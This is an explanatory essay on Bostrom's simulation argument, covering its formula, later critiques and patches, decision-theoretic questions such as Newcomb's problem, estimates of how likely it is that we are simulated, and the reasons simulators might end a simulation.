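# Simulation arguments and whether acts inside a simulated world could affect its survival

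## What does the simulation argument say?

The simulation argument starts from the possibility that civilizations far more advanced than ours run a great many computer simulations, detailed enough that the people inside are conscious. If they do, most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have reason to think that we do too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argues that at least one of three claims is true. The third is the simulation hypothesis, which is the claim that we live in a computer simulation, and Bostrom does not argue that this one in particular is true.

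He means ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilization simulates its own history, or variations on it, with conscious people inside. The simulators are the people, aliens or AI systems that run a simulation. Base reality is the level that is not simulated. Simulators could also end a simulation, which is called shutdown, so the argument may affect what we should do as well as what we should believe.

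### From brains to a fraction

Bostrom starts by assuming substrate-independence, the view in philosophy of mind that consciousness depends on a system's computational structure and not on its material. On this view, a silicon computer running a suitable program could have experiences. He needs only a modest version, in which copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), would produce experience. This version allows that a program that merely talks like a person might have no experiences. Bostrom does not defend the assumption, and someone who rejects it need not accept the rest of the argument, since on their view his simulations would contain no observers to count.

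The next step is an estimate of computing power. A computer with the mass of a large planet, working on principles that engineers already understand, might perform 10^42 operations per second (a 1 followed by 42 zeros). Estimates for a single human brain run from 10^14 operations per second, scaled up from the retina, to about 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Bostrom assumes 100 billion people living 50 years each, and estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. His inputs give a range about fifteen times higher, but the error doesn't affect the argument. Even at the top of the corrected range, the planet-sized computer could simulate one human history in about fifteen millionths of a second, and some two trillion of them in a year.

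Those figures cover little more than brains. Bostrom grants that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level would require radically new physics, but the simulators need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when someone looks. If an inhabitant spots an anomaly, the simulators can edit that inhabitant's memory or rewind a few seconds and run the scene again.

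The formula itself only counts people. Bostrom writes of a "posthuman" stage; in *The Simulation Argument* (2009) he speaks of technological maturity, which is the clearer term. It means that a civilization has acquired most of the technology that physical law and available resources allow. Let p be the share of civilizations at our level that reach technological maturity, i the share of mature civilizations that run ancestor simulations, and n the average number that each of these runs. The fraction f of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

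f = (p × i × n) / (p × i × n + 1)

Each civilization has one original history, which is the 1 in the denominator, and an average of p × i × n simulated ones. If every history contains about the same number of people, that number cancels out, and the fraction of people who live in simulations equals the fraction of histories that are simulated.

The fraction f can be close to 1 even when p and i are small, provided n is large enough. Suppose one civilization in a hundred reaches maturity (p = 0.01), one mature civilization in a hundred runs ancestor simulations (i = 0.01), and each of those runs a million (n = 1,000,000). Out of 10,000 civilizations, 100 mature and one runs simulations, producing a million simulated histories compared with 10,000 original ones. The product p × i × n is 100, so f = 100/101, or about 99%.

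The argument is strong only because n could be very large. If n is a million, at least half of all people live outside simulations only if p × i is one in a million or less. If n is two trillion, a year's output of the single computer above, p × i must be one in two trillion or less.

### Which observer are you?

The fraction f is a proportion of people, and turning it into a belief about oneself requires a further rule, the indifference principle. Under this principle, someone who cannot tell which of several observers they are should divide their credence (their degree of belief, expressed as a probability) equally among them. If 99% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you live in a simulation should be 99%.

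Bostrom supports this with an analogy from genetics. Suppose that some percentage of the population carries a certain DNA sequence that has no visible effects and no known link to any trait. Until you are tested, your credence that you carry the sequence should equal that percentage. This holds even though carriers and non-carriers are different people with different lives, as long as none of those differences is evidence of who carries it. He also points out that if nearly everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, nearly everyone wins the bet.

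The indifference principle covers only how to divide our belief among the observers we might be, given a population. It does not require us to divide belief evenly among rival theories whenever we lack evidence, a much bolder policy that can give contradictory answers depending on how the options are grouped. Bostrom also distinguishes the principle from the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that humanity probably will not last long. The doomsday argument treats us as if we were drawn at random from all people who will ever live, even though we know roughly when we live. The indifference principle applies only when we do not know which group we belong to.

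In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) responds to the suggestion that we might live before anyone has built a simulation by noting that people in simulations could say the same. If everyone guesses that they belong to a very early generation, almost everyone guesses wrong.

### A choice of three

Since n is enormous, f stays close to 1 unless p or i is close to 0. That gives the argument its conclusion. At least one of these holds:

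1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run ancestor simulations.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The first possibility would be bad news for us, because we have no evidence that our civilization is luckier than the rest. Bostrom thinks the most natural interpretation is that some powerful technology destroys most species that develop it, though a permanent collapse into primitive societies would also fit.

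The second requires a nearly universal distaste for simulations, since a few enthusiasts with large computers could simulate more people than exist in base reality. Advanced societies might all come to think it wrong to create people who will suffer, but they would still need laws that stop every dissenter. Or people everywhere might outgrow the wish to simulate their ancestors. Either way, Bostrom concludes, mature civilizations would contain almost no wealthy individuals with the full range of human desires and the freedom to act on them.

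The argument doesn't favor the third claim over the first two. Someone can accept all of Bostrom's reasoning and still think that we live in base reality, because they believe that civilizations nearly always perish early or nearly always choose not to run ancestor simulations. The 99% in the worked example depends on the values it assumes for p, i and n, and nobody knows the real values. Suppose someone assigns 20% credence to a world like the one in the example and 80% to a world where nobody ever runs an ancestor simulation. By Bostrom's reasoning, their credence that they live in a simulation should be about 0.2 × 0.99, or just under 20%.

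Bostrom's own estimates are in this middle range. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide credence roughly evenly among the three claims. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 article by Bostrom that puts the probability of the simulation hypothesis at around 20%. In the FAQ Bostrom says only that there is a "substantial probability" and prefers not to give a number. He also reports that people often accept the argument and find it obvious which of the three claims is true, but disagree about which one. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

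The argument resembles an old sceptical puzzle, in which a philosopher asks how you know that you are not a brain in a vat. The sceptic starts from doubt and demands a reason to drop it. Bostrom insists that his argument is different because he starts by accepting what scientists have learned about computers and physics, and draws from that a specific conclusion about how the world probably is. Critics have attacked several steps of the argument, especially the indifference principle.

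### The 2011 patch

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) identified a flaw in the formula in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. The formula treats all histories as equally populous, but they may not be. An ancestor simulation covers only the period before its simulators reached maturity. If the civilizations that go on to run simulations mature quickly, while the others remain immature for a very long time with huge populations, the simulated histories will be short and contain few people by comparison.

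Suppose that in the worked example, the one simulating civilization had 100 billion people before it matured, so its million simulations contain 10^17 people. Suppose also that each of the other 9,999 civilizations had ten thousand times as many people, or 10^15. Together they had about 10^19 people in base reality, so the true simulated fraction is about 1%, but the formula still gives 99%.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. The first adds an assumption that civilizations that never run many simulations do not have astronomically larger populations before maturity than civilizations that do. They show that the argument still holds with a gap of up to a factor of one million. If simulating civilizations typically have 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need to average more than 10^17 to exceed that gap. A planet with a steady 20 billion inhabitants would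 take about 100 million years to reach that total, which seems long enough for a species either to mature or to die out. This repair depends on n being much larger than the million in the worked example. With n at two trillion, the same p and i, and the full millionfold gap, the simulated fraction is about 99.5%.

The second repair uses the fact that we live near the start of the computer age. Suppose we rank everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor, and your rank is one billion. Every history that produces such a processor and has at least a billion births contains exactly one person of that rank, however long the history lasts. A civilization that lasts a hundred million years therefore gets no extra weight. Among people of your rank, those in simulations outnumber the rest whenever simulated histories outnumber original ones.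 This is enough for the argument, provided you have no other evidence that you live outside a simulation.

*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* attempts to put both versions into formal logic and reports that each still contains errors, despite the patches. It offers corrected versions but finds them much less impressive than the originals, partly because vague phrases such as "almost none" had concealed how much the conclusion allows. For example, if p and i are both one in a thousand, their product is one in a million, and it is unclear whether either p or i counts as "close to 0". But the argument still broadly holds. If n is very large, then either hardly anyone runs simulations or most people like us live in them, with few possibilities in between.

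### Deciding what to do

Even a moderate credence raises a practical question, and answering it requires a theory of choice. The standard approach is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good the chooser considers an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities if one performs the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why that last condition matters. It describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He overlooks the fact that studying raises his chance of passing.

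But "the probability of an outcome if one performs the act" can mean either how likely the outcome is, given the news that one performs the act, or how likely the act is to bring the outcome about. In everyday life the two nearly always agree. They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

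You face two boxes: a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone, or both. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast your choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you were forecast to take only that box, and left it empty if you were forecast to take both. Nobody can change the contents now.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
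|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, you judge an act by how good the world probably is, given that you perform it. If you take one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, so the choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, there is only a 1% chance that the million is there, so the choice is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. You should therefore take one box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that with these amounts evidential reasoning favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

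On causal decision theory, you judge an act by what it would cause. Your choice cannot cause money to appear in a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty. The chance that the million is there is the same for both acts, and taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more, so on this theory you should take both.

People who favour taking one box often point out that those who do so end up richer. The usual reply is that the set-up rewards irrationality. A causal decision theorist can agree that it would pay to become the sort of person who takes one box beforehand, and still hold that once the boxes are in front of you, leaving $1,000 behind gains you nothing. The dispute remains open. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured both. Among the 48 decision theorists who responded, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured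 both.

The pull of evidential reasoning also appears outside philosophy. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had people play a small version of Newcomb's problem for real money, with a sure $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. When the instructions said that an AI system had predicted their choice, between 41% and 45% gave up the sure dollar, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had set the contents. No AI actually made predictions, and the players were told nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy. Some people gave up the dollar even with the random device, so evidential reasoning can explain only part of the behaviour.

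The same disagreement arises without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Suppose the players are psychological twins who reason alike and know it. If one cooperates, the other very probably does too, although neither influences the other. Each twin's choice is a correlated choice, meaning one that others who reason alike, such as simulated copies, will probably make too. An evidential decision theorist counts the twin's likely cooperation as a reason to cooperate, but a causal decision theorist does not.

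Neal argues that the predictor in Newcomb's problem could be almost perfectly accurate about human beings only by simulating their thoughts in detail. If such a simulation is conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the real player or the simulated one, and you should give each a credence of one half. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box gains the real player $1,000,000, because the predictor fills the opaque box according to what you do. The average gain is $499,500, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. This result depends on the simulated player caring about what happens to the real one. If the simulated player is indifferent, causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, given how alike the two players are and that neither knows which they are.

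The chooser in Neal's case knows exactly how the simulation works and what it is for, but we know neither about any simulation that we might inhabit. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that you live in one, and that some precaution loses you one unit of whatever you value either way but does good only if simulators exist. It is worth taking if that good exceeds five units. But it is hard to know what simulators would respond to, and whether a given act would please them or bring on the shutdown it was meant to prevent. Bostrom advises living much as one otherwise would, and he considers the economist Robin Hanson's suggestions for living in a simulation to be weak reasons at best. Yet he also thinks it plausible that such considerations matter for how we create superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every task.

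## How likely is it that we are simulated?

If our credence that we are simulated is 20%, the precaution in the last example was worth taking if it would do more than five units of good. At 1%, it would have to do more than a hundred. Any practical conclusion about simulators depends on this credence, and Bostrom's formula does not give it. We can doubt whether simulated people like us exist in large numbers. We can also doubt whether, if they do, we should conclude that we are probably among them, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that inference.

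### Could there be many simulated people?

Bostrom assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences. If he is wrong, anyone who has experiences can infer from having them that they live in base reality. Most critics grant this assumption so that they can attack other parts of his argument, and it has had less scrutiny than it deserves.

Doubt about whether simulated people could be conscious should lower our credence that we are simulated. Someone who gives 50% credence to the view that simulated people could be conscious cannot give more than 50% to being one of them. But the question is still worth asking. Thomas (2024) points out in *Simulation Expectation* that the issue is what our evidence supports, and our evidence could support the simulation hypothesis even if conscious simulations are impossible and we have no way of knowing it.

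Another reason for doubt is the energy a simulation would need. Processing information takes energy, and the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that no computer in a universe like ours could have enough to simulate ours. He considers simulating the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution version of the Earth, and finds none of them feasible.

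Bostrom replied in the same year that such critiques miss the point because, as he argued in 2003, a simulation only has to appear real to the people inside it. He added that the simulators could use superintelligent AI to improvise details and could read the inhabitants' brains to anticipate where they are about to look. Our own brains produce dreams that convince us while they last. Even if base reality allows computers powerful enough for a complete simulation, the simulators could run many more simplified simulations than complete ones with the same computing power, so we would still probably be in a simplified one.

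This seems right as an answer to Vazza, since even his coarse Earth is a physical model, whereas Bostrom's simulators could simply decide what the instruments show. But physicists can estimate the computing needed for a physical model, and nobody has estimated how much it takes to keep every laboratory's results consistent for centuries. The reply also leaves physicists with little to test. In 2014 Beane and colleagues proposed looking for traces of a computational grid in the arrival directions of cosmic rays, and Bostrom answers that competent simulators would not use a grid that leaves such traces. If we are simulated in the way he describes, many ordinary scientific beliefs would also be false, such as the belief that distant stars exist in the detail we attribute to them.

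### Does the fraction apply to you?

Bostrom concludes that if most people with experiences like ours are simulated, you should be almost sure that you are too. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, denies that this follows. The indifference principle looks like an instance of the general rule that if a fraction x of people like you have some property, your credence that you have it should be x. This rule is false as stated, because if you know that you love spaghetti westerns, the fraction of people who like them is irrelevant. Weatherson shows that the rule still fails if we restrict it to properties that you don't know whether you have.

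Weatherson imagines a rational person called Rat, who knows that more than 90% of people like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, a combination that almost certainly nobody else has experienced. He then defines a "suman" as either an unsimulated person who has had that experience or a simulated person who has not. Since almost nobody has had it, the sumans are almost the same people as the simulated, and make up more than 85% of the population.

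Rat does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman. Under the repaired rule, she should be over 90% confident that she is simulated and over 85% confident that she is a suman, and therefore at least 75% confident that she is both. But only simulated people who have not had the experience are both, so Rat would have to be at least 75% confident that she did not have the experience last night, even though she knows she did.

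Weatherson argues that no purely formal restriction excludes "suman" without also excluding "simulated". The best remaining option is to apply the rule to a person's credences before she has any evidence. Bostrom then also needs the premise that everything you have since learned about yourself is equally likely whether or not you are simulated. Weatherson sees no good reason to accept this premise. Perhaps your evidence includes facts about your eyes, which a simulated person would not have. Having no reason to think that your evidence favours being unsimulated is also not a reason to think that it doesn't. He concludes that a person could know that most people like her are simulated and still, without being irrational, be very confident that she is not.

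Bostrom answered in 2005 that if most people like us are simulated, illusions about what we are physically made of are widespread, and anyone who learned this should stop trusting their senses on that one subject. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar point in his book *Reality+* (2022). Seeing a zebra is normally good evidence that there is a zebra, but not once you know that most zoos display holograms. Chalmers and Bostrom also argue that people in a rich enough simulation do have eyes, because their word "eyes" refers to the simulated organs they see with.

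These replies are convincing to someone who already knows that the fraction is high, but they don't explain how anyone could know this, which is the subject of the next objection.

### Selective scepticism

Bostrom uses what scientists have learned about computers to argue that there could be many simulated people. But to apply the indifference principle, he must also treat your evidence as neutral about whether your hands are real or simulated. In *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) questions whether Bostrom can do both. Surely you know at least as much about your own hands as about the limits of planet-sized computers. If you are simulated, the physics you have learned is the physics of the simulation, and the simulators' computers may use other materials and obey other laws.

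Bostrom answers that at least one of his three claims is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, at least one simulation exists and the third claim is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the original argument holds.

Birch replies to an earlier version of this answer by altering Bostrom's genetic analogy. In Birch's version, you learn that 60% of people carry a certain DNA sequence, but also that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the 60% figure. If you do have such a reason, you have evidence about your own case and should use that instead of the fraction. Either way, a credence of 60% doesn't follow. Bostrom's case in which we are not simulated has the same weakness, because once we suppose that we live in base reality, we cannot infer from the number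 of simulated people that we probably don't.

Birch argues that a simulated person could be confident only that somebody had enough computing power for at least one simulation. On this view, the person couldn't infer from the computers around them that the simulators' machine is at least as powerful, because simulators could fake the appearance of powerful computers without building them, perhaps for a single observer. Bostrom uses the same shortcut against Vazza.

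Birch allows an exception if you have reason to think that your exact experiences occur twice in the same world, once in a brain and once in a computer. You could then doubt which of the two observers you are without doubting your beliefs about physics, because both hold the same beliefs about the same world. But he thinks it very unlikely that a simulation would reproduce anyone's experiences exactly, and Bostrom concedes that an ancestor simulation would not.

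### The bookshelf and the squid people

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, builds his analysis around how much that inexactness should matter. He separates two versions of the simulation argument. One accepts our ordinary scientific picture of the world, including its estimates of computing power, and tries to show that on this picture we are probably simulated. The other does without those estimates and considers only how likely, before any evidence, our experiences were to occur in one place or another.

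In his main test case, roughly summarized, you are an office worker sitting by your bookshelf when government scientists, who have never misled you, announce on television that humanity is alone in a finite universe and will almost certainly reach technological maturity. It will then run exactly a billion ancestor simulations. The stars you see are real, though simulated people will see fake ones. Much historical detail will be lost, so nobody in the simulations will have the same books on their shelves as you.

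If you believe all of this, you think simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else, but you also know that you are not one of them, because you can see your books. To make you doubt that, someone would have to persuade you to keep the scientists' claims about the simulations but discard their claims about the books and the stars, even though all of these claims came from the same source. This is an example of Birch's selective scepticism, and our real situation is similar. Anyone who builds a picture of the world starting from the room they are in, and then adds simulations somewhere in its future, has already placed themselves outside those simulations.

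If the government instead announced that it would never simulate human beings, but would simulate a billion civilizations of squid people with tentacle arms, you would probably look at your hands and feel quite safe. You would be right to, on the version of the argument that starts from our ordinary picture. But if human hands are enough to show that you live in base reality, a bookshelf is enough too, because in both cases the picture you accept includes some feature of your experience that no simulated person shares.

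Carlsmith does not call this fatal to the version that starts from our ordinary picture, since its defenders might find a reason to trust the claims about computers and not the others. But he thinks the argument does not need those claims, and he uses a thought experiment to show why. You are a scientist in a white room, about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like yours, each facing an identical button. It would be rash to feel sure that you are the original. Now suppose the scanner used to make the copies cannot reproduce the random speckles of light in your visual field, so each copy sees different ones. Then you read a message from a student who has fixed the scanner so that it captures the speckles perfectly. It would be very odd if you could be sure you were the original until you read that message.

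On this view, appealing to the speckles or the books fails because, before you looked, those particular books were no more likely to be on an original shelf than on a simulated one. This is so whether or not the simulated people share them. Across all the possible worlds that contain one original planet and a billion simulated ones, and where each population hears that it is the original, your experiences could occur on any of the planets, and each planet is equally likely in advance. Having those experiences is therefore not evidence that you are on an original planet, and your credence that you are on one should be about a billionth of your credence that you live in a world of this kind.

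The same reasoning applies to the squid people, even though you are certainly not a squid. A world where humans simulate squid people is no more likely in advance than a world where, say, lions simulate humans who wrongly believe they will go on to simulate squid people. In the lions' world, someone on any of a billion simulated planets could look at human hands and hear the announcement you heard.

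This second version implies that you cannot be confident both that simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else and that you are not one of them. In Carlsmith's example, if you have 20% credence that there are 999,999 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one, your credence that you live in such a world and are unsimulated can be at most one in five million. This constraint on belief doesn't depend on any estimate of computing power, so Birch's objection doesn't affect it.

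The argument is less secure in other ways. It works best if your evidence consists only of your experiences, so someone who thinks that seeing real stars gives a person better evidence than seeing fake ones can resist it. It also depends on judgements about which worlds are equally likely in advance, which soon become hard to make. Suppose the government says that every simulated person has a small tag in their visual field identifying them as simulated, and you have no tag. Whether this is good evidence that you live in base reality depends on how likely it is, before any evidence, that simulators would create untagged people and mislead them about tags. Carlsmith finds this quite unclear. Finding something about ourselves that simulators would rarely produce is also not enough by itself to show that we are not simulated. If simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one,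 and a life as dull as yours is a million times more likely outside simulations than inside them, the odds are still a thousand to one that you are simulated.

Reasoning of this kind may also prove too much. Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, constructs a parallel argument that we are freak observers, which form through chance fluctuations of matter rather than through evolution and growth. He concludes that this sort of evidence can support neither that claim nor the claim that we are simulated. Carlsmith notes that nearly all freak observers would disintegrate within a moment, while simulated people need not, but he still expects parts of the two arguments to succeed or fail together. Infinite universes pose another problem, because the fraction of people who are simulated then has no definite value. Bostrom suggests measuring the fraction inside an expanding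 sphere and taking the limit, but Carlsmith says this approach faces significant problems.

### What to believe instead

Carlsmith considers someone who gives 20% credence to the claim that most people like us are simulated, but almost none to being simulated themselves. The constraint rules out this combination of beliefs but leaves open what should replace it, and he sets out several ways to revise it.

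| Revision | Credence in being simulated | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 20%, and accept that you are simulated if the claim is true | about 20% | Simulated people would have to be right about computers in a world they have never seen |
| Abandon the 20% | about 0% | It changes a forecast only to avoid an unwelcome conclusion |
| Keep most of the 20%, and add some credence in simulators whose computers are unlike anything we expect | about 36% | Nothing determines how much to add |
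| Keep the 20% as a forecast that applies if you are *not* simulated | almost 100% | Ordinary beliefs, such as that the stars are real, become almost certainly false |

The difficulty in the top row is larger than it looks. Suppose you are 99% sure of Bostrom's claims about computing power, and you assign a third of that 99% and all of the remaining 1% to being simulated. If you then learned that you are simulated, you should still be 97% sure of those claims (33/34), even though they would now describe a level of reality that nobody here has observed.

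Thomas defends the conclusion in the bottom row. Thomas agrees that we have little evidence about the actual ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, and asks what ratio we should expect if we are not simulated. Under that assumption, we can use our evidence about computers without facing Birch's worry.

Suppose that, if you are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and Thomas proves that the odds that you are simulated must be at least 10 to 1. If being an unsimulated person in a world with simulations gets one unit of credence, being an unsimulated person in a world without them gets nine, because the chances are 10% and 90%. Being a simulated person gets 100 units by the indifference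 principle, because there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one in a world with simulations. That gives 100 units for being simulated and 10 against, or odds of 10 to 1.

Thomas's argument does not require simulations to be likely, since a small chance of an enormous number is enough. Carlsmith, responding to an earlier version of the argument, gives an extreme example in which simulations seem prohibitively expensive, every government has promised not to run them, everyone alive considers them an abomination, and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Expert forecasters, who assume that they are not simulated, still allow one chance in a billion that humanity will survive and run a billion billion ancestor simulations. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated histories is then a billion to one. By Thomas's reasoning, people in that world should be almost certain that they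 are simulated, even though all the evidence suggests that nobody will ever run a simulation.

Carlsmith objects that nobody has to hold the forecast fixed. In Thomas's example, you could begin with 90% credence in a world without simulations and 10% in a world with them, then use the indifference principle to divide only the 10%. You end up with about 9.9% credence in being simulated and 0.1% in being unsimulated in a world full of simulations. Supposing you are not simulated, the chance of such a world has dropped from 10% to about 0.1%, and the expected ratio from 10 to about 0.11. Thomas's theorem still holds, but it guarantees only about one-to-nine odds that you are simulated.

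Both sets of credences are coherent, but each has a drawback. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's has to say that if we live in base reality, our descendants are very unlikely to run many simulations, even when nothing about their technology or politics suggests it. Under Thomas's, evidence that simulations will never happen barely reduces the near-certainty that we are simulated. The asteroid case makes this second drawback look more serious.

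Thomas also admits a tension within the argument, which relies on counting people in a chosen group, such as those who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. If the group is defined narrowly enough to reflect everything you know about yourself, few simulated people will belong to it and the expected ratio falls. If it is defined broadly, some of what you know may count as evidence against being simulated. For example, if we really know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, that may be such evidence, because simulators would need fewer resources to fake the emptiness than to simulate it. Thomas thinks the problem has an answer but offers it only tentatively.

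### What credence is defensible?

Few philosophers have published figures, and the figures do not all rest on the same assumptions. Bostrom (2003) favoured a roughly even division among the three claims, assuming that simulated people can be conscious and that mature civilizations would have enough computing power. In a 2008 version of his FAQ, which Carlsmith quotes, he placed the simulation hypothesis "something like in 20%-region, perhaps, maybe". In 2022, Chalmers put his credence that we are simulated above 25%. That figure allows for "sim blockers", his term for anything that would stop simulated people like us from becoming the majority, including the possibility that they would not be conscious.

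At the low end, Schwitzgebel (2014), in *1% Skepticism*, defends a credence of about 1% that some radically sceptical scenario is true. Simulation is only one of several such scenarios he considers. His figure is not directly comparable with the other estimates, because a large and stable simulation in which most everyday beliefs are true may not count as radically sceptical.

Theories about what we can infer from our own existence could change these numbers a lot. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours worlds with more observers who have your evidence, and simulations are an easy way to create them. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, your existence favours worlds where such observers make up a larger share of some wider group. This can count against a future full of simulations, because most people in an advanced civilization would probably be its own citizens,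 with lives quite unlike ours. Carlsmith prefers the self-indication assumption, but he thinks its clearest implication is that the universe is almost certainly infinite, and he does not know how to apply the assumption in that case.

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's constraint and largely keeps their existing forecasts can estimate the probability that we are simulated by multiplying three others: that simulated people would be conscious, that a convincing simulation is computationally feasible, and that, given both, simulated people like us vastly outnumber everyone else. A sceptical reader might choose 25%, 50% and 10%, which give a little over 1%, while a sympathetic one might choose 80%, 95% and 50%, which give 38%. Anything from about 1% to 40% is therefore defensible at present. Readers who settle on a much lower figure must be nearly certain that one of the conditions fails, or agree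 with Weatherson that the fraction of people like us who are simulated does not constrain our credence. A much higher figure is defensible only if one is close to certain that all the conditions hold, or adopts Thomas's argument and holds fixed a forecast that the simulation argument itself gives us reason to revise.

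## What could make simulators end a simulation?

You can think we may be simulated without thinking we are in danger. Suppose you have 20% credence that we live in a simulation, and you think a simulated world like ours has a 10% chance of being shut down this century. Your credence in shutdown this century should then be 2%. Arguments about how many people are simulated affect only the 20% figure. The 10% figure depends on why simulators end simulations, and we can influence it only if their reasons involve our behavior.

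Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) added shutdown to the standard lists of threats to humanity. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He ranks sudden disasters roughly by how likely they are to cause extinction, and puts shutdown third, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) and nuclear war, and just ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. He offers the ranking as a basis for discussion and gives no probability for shutdown. He includes it because he thinks the simulation hypothesis deserves a significant probability, and he argues that leaving shutdown out would be intellectually dishonest until someone refutes the argument for the hypothesis.

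Bostrom says only that our own actions or outside factors might prompt the simulators to shut down our simulation. Human activity creates most of the other large risks on his list, so people can hope to reduce them, but shutdown may be an exception.

### Endings we could not affect

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, describe ten ways a simulation might end, ranked by how probable they judge each to be. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, lists six triggers for ending a simulation that people inside it might be able to influence. The table combines the main entries from both.

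| What ends the simulation | What people inside could do about it |
|---|---|
| Its planned run is over, or it has answered the simulators' question | Nothing, unless they know the plan |
| An accident in the simulators' world, such as a power failure | Nothing |
| The simulators are simulated too, and someone ends their world | Nothing |
| Software errors build up until the simulators have to reload it | Probably nothing |
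| It needs too much computing | Limit what they build |
| It loses its value for research | Avoid whatever spoils the results |
| The simulators object morally to what is happening in it | Prevent what the simulators object to |
| The inhabitants find out that they are simulated | Avoid finding out |
| The inhabitants win a game they do not know they are in | Nothing deliberate |

Both lists also include the arrival of superintelligent AI, and Saad adds that the simulators might lose interest.

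Turchin and colleagues expect most simulations to be short, because short ones need fewer resources and few research questions or games would require a simulated universe to run until its natural end. They also adapt the doomsday argument. If the present is a random moment in our simulation's run, there is an even chance that the simulation has no more time left than it has already run. A simulation that began in 1900 would have an even chance of ending within about 126 years, and one that began with the first farms 10,000 years ago would have an even chance of ending within another 10,000. Nobody knows when ours would have begun, so we can learn very little from the calculation. Their conclusion that the likeliest kinds of simulation will end within a few hundred years depends more on a guess that simulators mostly want to study the period in which a civilization either invents advanced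 AI or destroys itself.

Simulations within simulations add to the danger, because our world would end if any of the worlds above it did, but the extra levels add little if simulated time runs much faster than the simulators' own. Turchin and colleagues note that it usually runs faster. Suppose it runs a thousand times faster at every level, and that simulators at every level have a 1% chance of ending their simulation in each year of their own time. For our own simulators, that 1% is spread over a thousand of our years, so our annual risk from them is about one in 100,000. The next level up adds only a thousandth of that, so nearly all the risk comes from our own simulators, however many levels lie above them.

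### Computing cost

The simulators' computer has to carry out every computation that happens inside the simulation. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulating even one technologically mature civilization might take too much computing power, and that if so, we should expect the simulators to shut our simulation down as we approached that stage. The philosopher Preston Greene explains in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) that ancestor simulations would need especially large amounts of computing power, because people inside them might run ancestor simulations too, and the people inside those might do the same, with no natural limit.

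If simulated people run their own simulations, the computing work grows very fast. The planet-sized computer in Bostrom's 2003 estimate could simulate a million human histories in about 15 seconds. If the people in each history run a million simulations, the same machine has to produce a trillion more histories, which takes about six months. Another generation adds a million trillion histories and nearly half a million years. Greene calls this the hanging problem, because a program that contains a full copy of itself never finishes. Programmers today usually stop such a program, which is simpler and safer than repairing it while it runs. Greene suggests that simulators might do the same.

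One objection is that the same reasoning may give us cause to fear population growth, space travel and ordinary computers, since they also add to the computing needed to simulate us. Greene grants that they may carry some risk, but he thinks it is of a different kind. A huge computer that proves theorems needs a limited amount of computing that the simulators can predict in advance, whereas a computer that runs ancestor simulations has no such limit unless somebody imposes one.

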